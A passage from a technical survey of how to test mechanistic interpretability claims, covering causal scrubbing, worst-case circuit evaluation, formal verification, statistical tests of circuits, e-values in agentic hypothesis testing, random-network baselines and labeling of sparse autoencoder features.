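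### Random swaps, joins and the single worst swap

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) presents the XOR and addition examples of cancellation. The comments under the post usefully discuss what an adversary should be free to choose.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, argued that the method is best understood as working out one especially demanding prediction of a hypothesis. False hypotheses can make true predictions, so passing the test proves little. But if a hypothesis is true, every set of swaps it permits should be harmless, so the tester can pick the set that makes the hypothesis look worst. As far as Shlegeris could tell, this was equivalent to letting an adversary choose a second hypothesis and scrubbing the join of the two.

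Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another of the method's inventors, replied that one harsher test does not correspond to any join. In that test, the tester takes all the inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent and replaces them with whichever one does the most damage. A join can only divide the inputs into smaller groups, and scrubbing still draws at random within each group.

The worst swap can do far more damage than random swaps. Suppose a hypothesis treats 1,000 texts as equivalent at some node, and one of them has an unusual activation there that ruins the output of any other text that receives it. The worst swap gives this activation to all 999 other texts and ruins their outputs. With random swaps, each of those texts receives it one time in 1,000, so on average about one output is ruined and the mean loss barely changes. A join doesn't help, because if the adversary puts the bad text in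 a group of k texts, the k − 1 others each receive its activation with probability 1/k, which again ruins fewer than one output on average.

The XOR example shows the difference between the tests on a smaller scale. The model outputs the first bit, but the false hypothesis is that it outputs the second. This hypothesis permits swaps between 00 and 10 and between 01 and 11.

| Test | Errors on 00, 10, 01, 11 | Average error |
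|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| All permitted swaps, at random | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The adversary's most damaging join | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| The worst permitted swap for each input | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

The adversary gets 0.75 by adding the claim that the model distinguishes 01 from 11. This forbids the swaps that were helping the model and leaves those that were hurting it. The worst-swap test also swaps 00 with 10 every time instead of half the time.

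David Lindner, a co-author of the post, agreed that scoring a hypothesis by the loss of its worst experiment would avoid the cancellation. (Garriga-Alonso pointed out that this was the worst-swap test, not Shlegeris's.) Lindner expected other problems, because a maximum is less smooth than an average and gives less information about how wrong the hypothesis is. These problems matter to people who revise a hypothesis in small steps and want to see the score rise, but they matter less to people trying to refute it, since one bad case can be enough.

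Whether a single bad run refutes a hypothesis depends on the tolerance. "The average logit difference may fall by at most 10%" doesn't settle the question, because it limits only the average. A hypothesis that will be tested with a worst-case search needs a tolerance for individual cases, such as a limit on how far any one output may move, or on how often outputs may move more than a set amount.

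The adversary must also look for the largest change in score, rather than the lowest score. In a hard round of the guessing game, the intact model scores 0, and the swaps that h1 permits produce either "I don't know", which also scores 0, or the correct answer, which scores 10. h1 is false for these rounds, but an adversary looking for low scores would miss this because no permitted swap lowers the score. It would find the jump from 0 to 10 if it looked for large changes in either direction.

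### What the scheme cannot yet do

Researchers may redraw the model graph in any equivalent form, and the adversary needs the same freedom. For example, if a researcher splits a noise term into two halves, the adversary must be able to require that both halves come from the same input. Redwood Research samples terms separately by default partly because either side in such a contest should be able to ask for them to be sampled together.

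A problem arises when the adversary's version of the graph is incompatible with the original. For example, one side might write a sum as (a + b) + c and the other as a + (b + c). The first graph has a node for a + b, the second has a node for b + c, and no way of doing the sum in two additions includes both. A swap at one of these nodes has no obvious counterpart in the other graph, so "permitted by both" is undefined. Graphs of real networks can differ much more. Redwood Research called this incompatibility "a pretty bad problem" because redrawing the graph is so useful in practice, and reported in 2022 that ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for a while without solving it.

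A searching agent can partly avoid this problem by reporting a particular intervention on the actual model, along with the measured output. The tester then only has to decide whether the original hypothesis permits that intervention, without a join. The join is still necessary if the agent objects that the hypothesis neglects some general fact about the network.

Even with a working join, the scheme would not catch every false hypothesis. Redwood Research conjectures, without proof, that any check that rejects all false explanations is NP-hard, which would make it at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient general algorithm. Its reasoning is that explanations of networks are defeasible, meaning that a further fact can overturn even a good explanation, though it cannot overturn a valid proof. The adversary searches for such facts, and a false explanation survives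 if the search fails. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines the related question of how hard it is to find circuits.

Redwood Research also expected that people would by default be unable to understand explanations produced in this way. It was not very worried, since it thought AI systems or hand-written programs might use them instead of people. That reassurance does not apply when people write the hypotheses.

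### A worst-case look at three published circuits

Garriga-Alonso later applied the idea of looking at bad cases to real circuits. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso compared three circuits from the literature, the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits, with the models they came from. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a two-digit number above 94. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer transformer without MLP blocks, predicts the next parameter name in a partly written description of a Python function's parameters.

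Each test used a clean input x, which the circuit had to process, and a corrupted input x̃. For every connection outside the circuit, the experimenters replaced the sending component's contribution on x with its contribution on x̃. This is resampling ablation applied to single connections, so one component can send its normal output to some later components and a corrupted output to others.

They measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities M and the circuit's probabilities C:

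D(M‖C) = Σ M(t) ln(M(t) / C(t)), summed over all tokens t.

The divergence is zero if the model and the circuit assign identical probabilities, and it grows when the circuit assigns a low probability to a token that the model assigns a high one. If the model assigns a token probability 1 and the circuit assigns it probability q, the divergence is −ln q. In that case, a divergence of 5.15 means q is about 0.6%, and 14.64 means q is less than one in two million.

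For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs and tested all one million combinations. The original work on these circuits had paired the inputs more carefully. In IOI, for example, the clean and corrupted sentences shared a place and object and differed only in the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso deliberately mixed the inputs freely because the account of name movers and S-inhibition heads doesn't depend on places or objects. They also tested a million pairs matched in the original way.

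| Circuit | Mean, free mixing | 99th percentile, free mixing | Maximum, free mixing | Mean, matched | Maximum, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

With free mixing, the IOI circuit already does badly on the average pair, so that result mainly shows that the circuit's performance depends heavily on how the experimenter chooses the corrupted inputs. The matched pairs are a better reason to look at the extremes, because their mean of 0.59 looks respectable while their maximum is 15 times as high and more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

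The worst freely mixed IOI pair had the clean input "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The corrupted input was about Samuel, Adam and Daniel, and a drink in a garden. The model's answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's three most likely tokens were "them", "the" and "Daniel".

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst sentences involved romantic objects. They suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when someone gives a kiss or a necklace. The ten worst freely mixed pairs are weak evidence for this pattern. Six involve a kiss or a necklace and four a basketball, and all four kisses come from the same sentence about Erica and Justin, paired with different corrupted inputs. Across all the pairs, kisses and necklaces do especially badly at the high percentiles, although some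 other combinations of object and place do badly too. Nobody had yet found the mechanism. The dataset has only eight objects, and they ask what would happen with others, such as an atomic bomb.

The list of the ten worst freely mixed pairs is also inconsistent. For a sentence in which Kevin gives Allison a necklace, the circuit and the model have the same most likely token, "Allison", yet the listed divergence is 13.50. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so the circuit's most likely token must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,000. If the model were certain of that token, the divergence could be at most about 11. One of the Erica sentences has the same problem, so the exact sizes of the largest divergences deserve some caution.

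The worst matched pairs are clearer evidence. The ten listed are all different sentences, and seven involve a kiss or a necklace. In every one, the model correctly names the recipient and the circuit names the giver. For example, when Steven gives a kiss to someone at the hospital, the model answers "Alicia" and the circuit answers "Steven". The circuit gets the task itself wrong on ordinary sentences from the task, with corrupted inputs of the kind its discoverers had in mind.

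In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst freely mixed pairs use the same corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicts "file" even though the clean function has no such parameter. Whether this is a fair counterexample depends on what the hypothesis covers. The experimenters could not confirm any general explanation of the docstring failures.

The greater-than circuit performed best. Its most likely token matched the model's in all ten of the worst freely mixed cases. The remaining divergence arose because a sentence with the year 1694 allows only five completions, while a corrupted sentence with the year 1601 allows almost any number. Someone who understood the task could have predicted that such pairs would be the hardest.

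### How many samples a percentile needs

The maximum of a sample is weak evidence about inputs outside the sample, but a percentile can be estimated with a guarantee. To get a number that is very probably at least as large as the true p-th percentile of the divergences, with p written as a fraction, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso draw n independent samples, sort them from low to high and take the one in position ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a safety margin and the brackets mean rounding up.

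This number is too low only if at least ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ samples fall below the true percentile. Each sample does so with probability p, so the number of them follows a binomial distribution, and the probability that the bound holds is

F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p),

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution. For the 99th percentile, 95% confidence and a margin of 0.005, the smallest sufficient sample is 1,049. The bound is then the sixth-largest divergence in the sample. It fails if five or fewer samples come from the worst 1% of cases, when the expected number is between ten and eleven.

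Simpler formulas require more samples for the same guarantee. The Chernoff bound requires 1,937 and Hoeffding's inequality requires 59,915. Rarer cases also require many samples, such as 31,236 for the 99.9th percentile at 99.9% confidence with a margin of 0.0005.

The guarantee requires independent samples, but the million freely mixed pairs are not independent because each sentence appears in 1,000 of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore cautiously count them as 1,000 samples, which gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile with the same margin. The million matched pairs were drawn independently, so the estimates of their percentiles are much more reliable.

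A bound on a percentile of a circuit's error doesn't limit its worst case. A circuit can satisfy a bound on the 99th percentile and still be arbitrarily wrong on the other 1% of inputs. The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the sample.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* sampled inputs at random and sorted the results, without an adversary that learned from earlier results. The maxima it reported are therefore lower bounds on how badly these circuits can fail. A directed search would use each result to choose the next input. After a bad result on a sentence with a necklace, for example, it might try a bracelet, a wedding ring or a love letter. Wang and colleagues' greedy search for sets of heads was directed in this sense, but it varied the damage to the network rather than the input sentences.

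### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

The 2024 results are now a standard reference for the point that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites them for it. It also warns about testing circuits by component instead of by connection. If every connection of a chosen component stays intact, the circuit can use routes that its discoverers never identified, which makes it look better than it is.

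*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues against relying on single inputs. A circuit may compute a very different function from the model and still agree with it on one input. Adding correct connections to a circuit can also make it worse on one input while bringing it closer to the model overall. This is a good reason not to rank circuits by their worst case, but a hypothesis about every input in its scope is still false if it fails on one of them by more than the tolerance.

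The model's own mistakes are a good place for an adversary to look. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often circuits choose the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. On IOI with mean ablation, the original 26-head circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Three circuits found by automated methods agreed with the model on at most 41.7% of its errors, even though those methods aimed to match the model's full output rather than the correct answer.

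Averages hide a circuit's failure to explain the model's errors because those errors are rare. GPT-2 small made 225 errors on a test set of 26,000 IOI prompts, less than 1%. A circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model more than 99% of the time without explaining any of these errors.

The rarity of wrong answers doesn't fully explain why circuits reproduce them less well. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, a version of Google's Gemma 2 was wrong on 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit. With 1% of the connections, the circuit reproduced 80.3% of the model's right choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Part of the gap arises because models tend to be unsure when they are wrong, so a small disturbance can change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers on which the model was equally unsure, several of the gaps on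 science questions shrank, but the IOI gaps remained.

They then searched for the missing parts of the IOI circuit. The search chose from 3,574 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence, looking for a small set that, when restored, reproduced the model's errors while still matching its correct answers. On the held-out prompts, restoring 63 of them raised the circuit's agreement with the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding random sets of similar size did worse, and so did shifting the output towards the wrong name. In one case, a restored computation changed what the S-inhibition and name-mover heads attended to, and the circuit then made the same mistake as the model, answering "Courtney" instead of "Sara".

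So the original circuit describes how GPT-2 small solves the task much better than it describes the model's overall behavior on the task, including its errors. Zhang and colleagues found many errors that the circuit doesn't reproduce, but these are counterexamples only if the hypothesis claims that the 26 heads account for the model's choices on IOI sentences, and not just for how it solves the task.

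### Proving agreement over a whole region

Sampling and searching can both miss the worst case. For small networks, a program called a verifier can sometimes rule out a bad case altogether. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used one to find circuits that stay close to the model on every input in a continuous region. With f_G for the full network, f_C for the circuit and δ for the tolerance, the requirement is

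‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the region.

The region consists of all small changes to a batch of images. The verifier takes the network and a copy of the circuit, both given the same input, and either proves that their outputs never differ by more than δ or fails to prove it.

Hadad and colleagues ran the same search for small circuits twice on each of four image datasets, once checking each candidate on sampled inputs and once requiring a proof. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits that passed on samples were robust over the whole region. All the circuits found by requiring a proof were robust, and they were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they averaged 19 convolutional filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern across an image), compared with 16 for the circuits checked on samples.

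The proofs took about 50 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling. Verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. This definition is also awkward to apply to text, because changing "drink" to "kiss" is not a small movement within a continuous region.

Hadad and colleagues also applied the same technique to interventions, letting the activations outside the circuit take any values that inputs in a region could produce. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this stricter test between 33% and 63% of the time.

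Even a proof of this kind concerns only whether the outputs agree. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two input bits, x1 and x2, and six nodes, which hold

v1 = x2, v2 = x1, v3 = x1, v4 = x1 ⊕ x2, v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, v6 = 0,

where ⊕ is XOR. The output is the XOR of all six, which always equals x2. A circuit with only v1 matches the network on every input, and so does a circuit with only v2 and v4, because x1 ⊕ x1 ⊕ x2 = x2. The two circuits have no node in common, and neither has a worst case to find. Both still match if the remaining nodes take their values from another input, provided that the same input supplies them all, since those values then cancel. The adversary has to swap nodes separately. If it replaces v2 alone, with its value from an input where x1 is different, the output flips, which refutes the claim that only v1 matters.

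## Statistical tests of claims about circuits

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, so a disagreement between the circuit and the model may be an accident of the sample. They use a statistical test to judge whether chance could plausibly explain the disagreement. The tester assumes that a claim, called the null hypothesis, is true and calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one under that assumption. The tester rejects the null if the p-value falls below a threshold α chosen in advance, usually 5%. This threshold limits how often testers reject a true null (a type I error), but not how often they fail to reject a false one (a type II error). A p-value above α therefore doesn't show that the null is true, since the sample may have been too small to show that it is false.

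### Three strict tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote tests for three properties that people expect of a circuit. The circuit should do the task as well as the full model, the model should be unable to do the task without the circuit, and the circuit should have no unnecessary parts. They ran the tests on six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer, so the researchers knew the true circuits. The other four were the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, the docstring circuit, and an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer.

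C is the circuit, M is the model, and s is the score on an input X with correct answer Y. For IOI, the score is the logit difference.

**Equivalence.** Let Δ = s(C(X), Y) − s(M(X), Y), the circuit's lead over the model on one input. The null hypothesis is

|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε.

The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other. Shi and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so to pass, the circuit has to outperform the model on between 40% and 60% of inputs. None of the four circuits from trained models came close, and the test rejected the null for all four. The Tracr circuits give exactly the same output as their models, so neither ever outperforms the other and the test doesn't work on them. Shi and colleagues counted them as passing.

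This test counts wins and ignores their size. A circuit fails if it always scores very slightly below the model, but can pass if it has large errors in both directions.

**Independence.** Let R be what remains of the model after the experimenter knocks out the circuit. The null hypothesis is

s(R(X), Y) ⊥ s(M(X), Y),

where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". If the circuit does all the work, the model's score on an input should reveal nothing about the score of the remainder. Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between the two scores, then shuffled the model's scores among the inputs many times to see how often chance produced a dependence as strong. The p-value was 0.669 for the induction circuit, 0.01 for IOI and docstring, and 0.000 after rounding for greater-than.

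**Minimality.** Let δ(e, C) be the average absolute change in score when the experimenter removes the connection e from the circuit. To judge whether a change is large, Shi and colleagues needed to know how much change a useless connection causes. They added a random path to the circuit, which gave an inflated circuit C′, and assumed that the new path was useless. Then they removed one of its connections, e′. The null hypothesis for a connection e in the original circuit is

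P(δ(e, C) > δ(e′, C′)) > 0.9.

Under this hypothesis, removing connection e matters more than removing a useless connection in over 90% of comparisons. Rejecting the hypothesis for even one connection means that the circuit contains an unnecessary connection. Testing many connections makes false alarms more likely, so Shi and colleagues divided the significance level α by the number of connections they tested (the Bonferroni correction).

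| Circuit | Inputs on which it beat the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (two circuits) | none, always tied | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass | pass |
| IOI | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | unclear |

The paper describes the docstring circuit as minimal in the main text, but reports in an appendix that fewer than half of its connections can be distinguished from useless ones. The caption of the main results table also describes a tick as a rejected null hypothesis. This must be a mistake, because the text treats a retained null as a pass, and if the caption were right, the compiled circuits would be the ones that failed.

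The greater-than and IOI circuits both failed the minimality test. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections and about 20% of the IOI circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

### Passing because the sample is small

In all three strict tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit. Passing means only that the test did not reject this hypothesis, and a test with little data rarely rejects even a false one.

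The result of the equivalence test depends heavily on the number of inputs. A circuit that beats the model on 3 of 10 inputs passes, with a p-value of about 0.44, but one that beats it on 30 of 100 fails, with a p-value of about 0.025. With ten inputs, a circuit whose true rate of beating the model is 24%, as the IOI circuit's seems to be, would pass about 73% of the time. With six or fewer, every circuit passes, because the p-value stays above 0.05 even if the circuit does worse than the model on every input.

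The induction circuit passed the independence test, but for this reason the result deserves some suspicion. The dataset had only 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study type II errors for the equivalence and independence tests. To judge the result, a reader would need the test's detection rate, which is the probability that it rejects a flawed circuit.

Large samples cause the opposite problem. The equivalence test has a tolerance, ε, but the independence test has none, so with enough data the independence test will reject a circuit over a dependence too small to matter.

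*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is a good example of how to report a null hypothesis that was not rejected. It compares circuits found on rare tokens with circuits found on common ones, for the task of copying a token from earlier in the text. The circuits had different connections, but there was no reliable evidence that they computed different things. The paper reports that its test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy difference of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so readers can judge how large a difference it might have missed. The researchers also trained small transformers to use two different mechanisms and confirmed that their method could tell these apart.

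### Comparison with random circuits

Shi and colleagues also devised two looser tests, which compare the circuit with random circuits instead of an ideal. For the sufficiency test, let F(M, C) measure how far the circuit's scores are from the model's, so that lower is better, and let C_r be a random circuit. The null hypothesis is

P(F(M, C) < F(M, C_r)) < q,

with q set to 0.9. In words, the circuit is closer to the model than a random circuit is less than 90% of the time. This null describes an unremarkable circuit, so here rejection is the good result.

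Comparing a circuit with too few random circuits makes it harder for the circuit to pass the test. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits, and by their formula the circuit being tested must outperform at least 96 of them. With 28 or fewer, it would fail even if it outperformed them all.

The difficulty of the test also depends on the size of the random circuits, because a large one may contain the whole real circuit by chance and should then perform about as well as the real one. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, while the docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits with 30%.

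The partial necessity test compares the damage from knocking out each circuit. Its null hypothesis is

P(knocking out C does more damage than knocking out C_r) ≤ q.

All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model. When the replacement activations came from a corrupted input, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the IOI or greater-than circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

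Outscoring random circuits can be an easy test to pass. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a circuit of six attention heads in a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from collisions. The circuit scored 0.953 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score for 200 random sets of six heads was 0.869, and eight of those sets scored at least as high as the circuit. This circuit would pass the sufficiency test with q at 0.9 but not at 0.95.

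### Testing until something turns up

These tests assume that the researcher plans one analysis and carries it out once. An AI agent is more likely to run a test, look at the result and try something else. If it runs 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level, the chance of at least one rejection is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. An agent that instead keeps adding data to the same test and recalculating the p-value is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*).

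Agents can recreate these errors without bad intentions. Lindon, of Netflix, argues that they do so simply because they optimise for finding an answer. Unlike human researchers, however, agents can be reset and rerun. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes replaying an agent on resampled versions of the data to detect and correct for the effect of its search.

E-values offer a way to control the error without fixing the number of tests in advance. An e-value is a number e ≥ 0, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true:

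E[e] ≤ 1 under the null.

A large e-value is evidence against the null. An e-value is like the payout from a $1 bet against the null, where the average payout is by definition at most $1 if the null is true. The chance of a payout of $20 or more is then at most 1 in 20, since a higher chance would push the average above $1. In general, rejecting the null when e ≥ 1/α keeps the probability of a type I error at or below α.

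The agent combines several tests by multiplying their e-values, which is equivalent to staking its whole balance on each new test. If four tests give e-values of 3, 0.8, 4 and 2.5, the combined e-value is 24.

| Test | E-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 24 |

The threshold for a 5% error rate is 1/0.05 = 20, so the agent can reject the null after the fourth test, even if it didn't decide beforehand to run four. If the null is true, each new bet leaves the balance the same or lower on average, whatever the agent has seen so far. The chance that the balance ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, whatever rule the agent uses to decide when to stop.

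The guarantee holds only if the agent chooses each test before seeing the data for it and counts every test. If the agent left out the unfavorable 0.8, the product would be 30 instead of 24, and the 5% limit would no longer hold.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) applies this kind of sequential testing to interventions on circuits, where researchers often scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as results come in.

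### POPPER

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system of language-model agents built on this method. The system is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that scientists can refute hypotheses but never prove them. It tests hypotheses from biology, economics and other fields, not hypotheses about neural networks.

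Given a hypothesis, one agent designs an experiment, a relevance checker discards experiments that don't bear on the hypothesis, and another agent writes and runs the analysis, which produces a p-value. The design agent sees descriptions of the datasets but not the data. POPPER converts each p-value p into an e-value with the formula

e = κ p^(κ − 1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.5 this is 1/(2√p). The conversion is cautious, since a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2.

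In one example the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. The first experiment looked for physical interactions between proteins and gave p = 1, which lowered the product to 0.5. The second looked for correlated gene activity and gave p = 0.0088, which raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth looked at rare genetic variants and gave p = 0.00047, and the product reached 30.78, well above the threshold of 10 for a 10% error rate. (These figures fit κ = 0.5 if the third experiment counted as p = 1.)

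POPPER tries to reject the negation of the hypothesis that a person gives it, not the hypothesis itself. In this example, the null hypothesis is that ZAP70 does *not* regulate interleukin-2. The agents test consequences of this null, and if they can reject it, POPPER counts the original hypothesis as validated. It therefore controls the probability of validating a false hypothesis. If the agents can't reject the null, the original hypothesis remains unvalidated but has not been refuted.

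Unlike POPPER, an agent that searches for counterexamples takes as its null that the person's hypothesis holds within its tolerance, as in the strict tests of circuits. A type I error is then a false report of a failure, and POPPER's guarantee does not limit how often such an agent would miss a real failure.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three benchmarks with a 10% limit on the false positive rate. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the datasets, which destroyed any real relationship. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER validated 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of the false hypotheses and 64%, 58% and 59% of the true ones. Huang and colleagues count the 10.3% as within the limit because it is less than one standard deviation above 10%. When they combined the p-values by a traditional method that does not account for optional stopping, the false positive rates were between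 17% and 31%.

The mathematical guarantee holds only if the agents run valid and relevant tests. Without the relevance checker, POPPER validated up to 34% of the false hypotheses. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, it validated 78% of false hypotheses on the interleukin-2 benchmark. In 128 failed runs, the most common fault was misinterpreting a p-value (36%), and in 17% the experiment did not follow logically from the hypothesis. *Fisher-R1* (2026) found that newer agents may still make subtle errors on well-defined statistical tests.

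Nine computational biologists also tested a sample of the interleukin-2 hypotheses. POPPER's error rate and power were similar to theirs, and it was 9.7 times faster. The sample had only 18 tasks, so it provides weak evidence that POPPER and the experts have the same error rate and power.

### Testing in both directions

Zhou and colleagues run two sequential tests during the same audit of an AI system. The first null hypothesis is that the system has no failure mode, meaning no sizeable group of inputs on which its average score falls below a threshold. Rejecting it shows that the system has a failure mode. The second null is that the auditor's search strategy will reach a failure mode within its budget. Rejecting that one shows only that the system passed this particular audit.

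Both nulls can be false at once if the system has a failure mode that the auditor's strategy doesn't find. Zhou and colleagues saw this in simulations, where auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed a deliberately degraded system. They prove that a pass certifies the whole system only if the strategy is sure to find a failure mode whenever one exists, and then only in the limit of a very large budget. They also prove that no valid test of the second null can be informative before the auditor has used up the budget.

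An auditor with a good strategy can reject the first null quickly. One that knew the location of the simulated failure needed only 15 to 25 observations.

### Searching through many hypotheses

E-values make it safe to test one hypothesis repeatedly, but not to test many hypotheses and report the best, as *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) points out. Huang and colleagues describe the extreme case in which every hypothesis that enters POPPER is false. POPPER will then validate few hypotheses, but all of those will be wrong.

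*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang et al., 2026) measured how often language-model agents report false patterns in another model's behaviour. One task was to find out when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. When the agents relied on their own judgement, at least 40% of the patterns they reported were false, and with some search methods nearly all were.

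Madras and colleagues then filtered the reports with e-values. Suppose the agent may test up to K hypotheses and the target share of false discoveries is α. The filter ranks the hypotheses from largest e-value to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(kα), and accepts the top k hypotheses. With K = 100 and a target of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 1,000, but ten discoveries need only at least 100 each. The filter reduced the share of false discoveries to around 10%, but it also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

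If the tolerance applies to each input, a single counterexample doesn't need a statistical test, because anyone can check it by running the model on that input again. A test is needed when the tolerance applies to an average or a frequency, or when an agent claims to have found a class of failures after seeing a few examples.

### Explanations of random networks

Méloux and colleagues named their paper on explanations of random networks after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, the researchers found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

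Correcting for the number of comparisons fixes the easy cases. In the harder ones, a result is far better than chance but no better than the same method achieves on a random network. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose to apply the method to B copies of the network with random parameters and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1).

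This can be cheap, since 20 copies are enough to get a p-value below 5%.

Probes are simple classifiers that read a property of the text from a network's activations. To measure how much the trained layers add, one test compares probes on the trained network with probes on copies whose layers are random. On BERT, an early Google language model, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the numbers that encode each token and survives a pass through random layers.

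Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. These are auxiliary networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that in many settings, autoencoders trained on random transformers got about the same interpretability scores as those trained on trained transformers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) kept the transformer intact and made parts of the autoencoder random. The partly random autoencoder's features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. A convincing description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the feature, or even that training produced it.

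The random baseline determines what a comparison can rule out. Comparing against a network with random parameters tests whether the result depends on training. Shi and colleagues draw their random circuits from the trained model, so comparing against those tests whether the proposed circuit does better than other sets of components. Shuffling the labels tests whether the result depends on the real answers.

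Méloux and colleagues regard beating even a good random baseline as a weak test. Networks often contain several pathways that could each produce the same behaviour, so incompatible explanations can fit equally well and all beat the random ones. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't always decide between them. In a small example with two interchangeable pathways, this preference ruled out neither explanation, and only interventions on single components distinguished them. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to test an explanation against explicit rival hypotheses about the computation, and to report all the explanations that survive.

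With an explicit rival hypothesis, an agent can also focus its search on inputs where the two hypotheses disagree, as with the two versions of the count check in the parenthesis model. Comparing a circuit with a thousand random ones would not identify such inputs.

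## AI agents that search for inputs contradicting a claim about a feature

The simplest version of the proposal deals with one feature at a time. A person claims that a feature fires on texts with a certain property, such as being in French, and a language model writes new texts to contradict the claim. A counterexample can be a false positive, where the feature fires on a text without the property, or a false negative, where it does not fire on a text with the property. Measuring the activation is easy, but deciding whether the text has the property can be hard.

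Many of the features that researchers label today come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the auxiliary networks that break activations down into many features. An SAE typically reads the residual stream at one token position, a list of numbers h, and computes a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero. From z it rebuilds an approximation of h:

ĥ = b + Σ z_f d_f, summed over all features f,

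where b is a fixed offset, d_f is the direction that belongs to feature f, and z_f is that feature's activation. Training keeps ĥ close to h while keeping few entries of z active. It produces directions without names, so a person or a language model adds a label afterwards, usually after reading the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. Those passages are a biased sample, because they include nothing on which the feature failed to fire.

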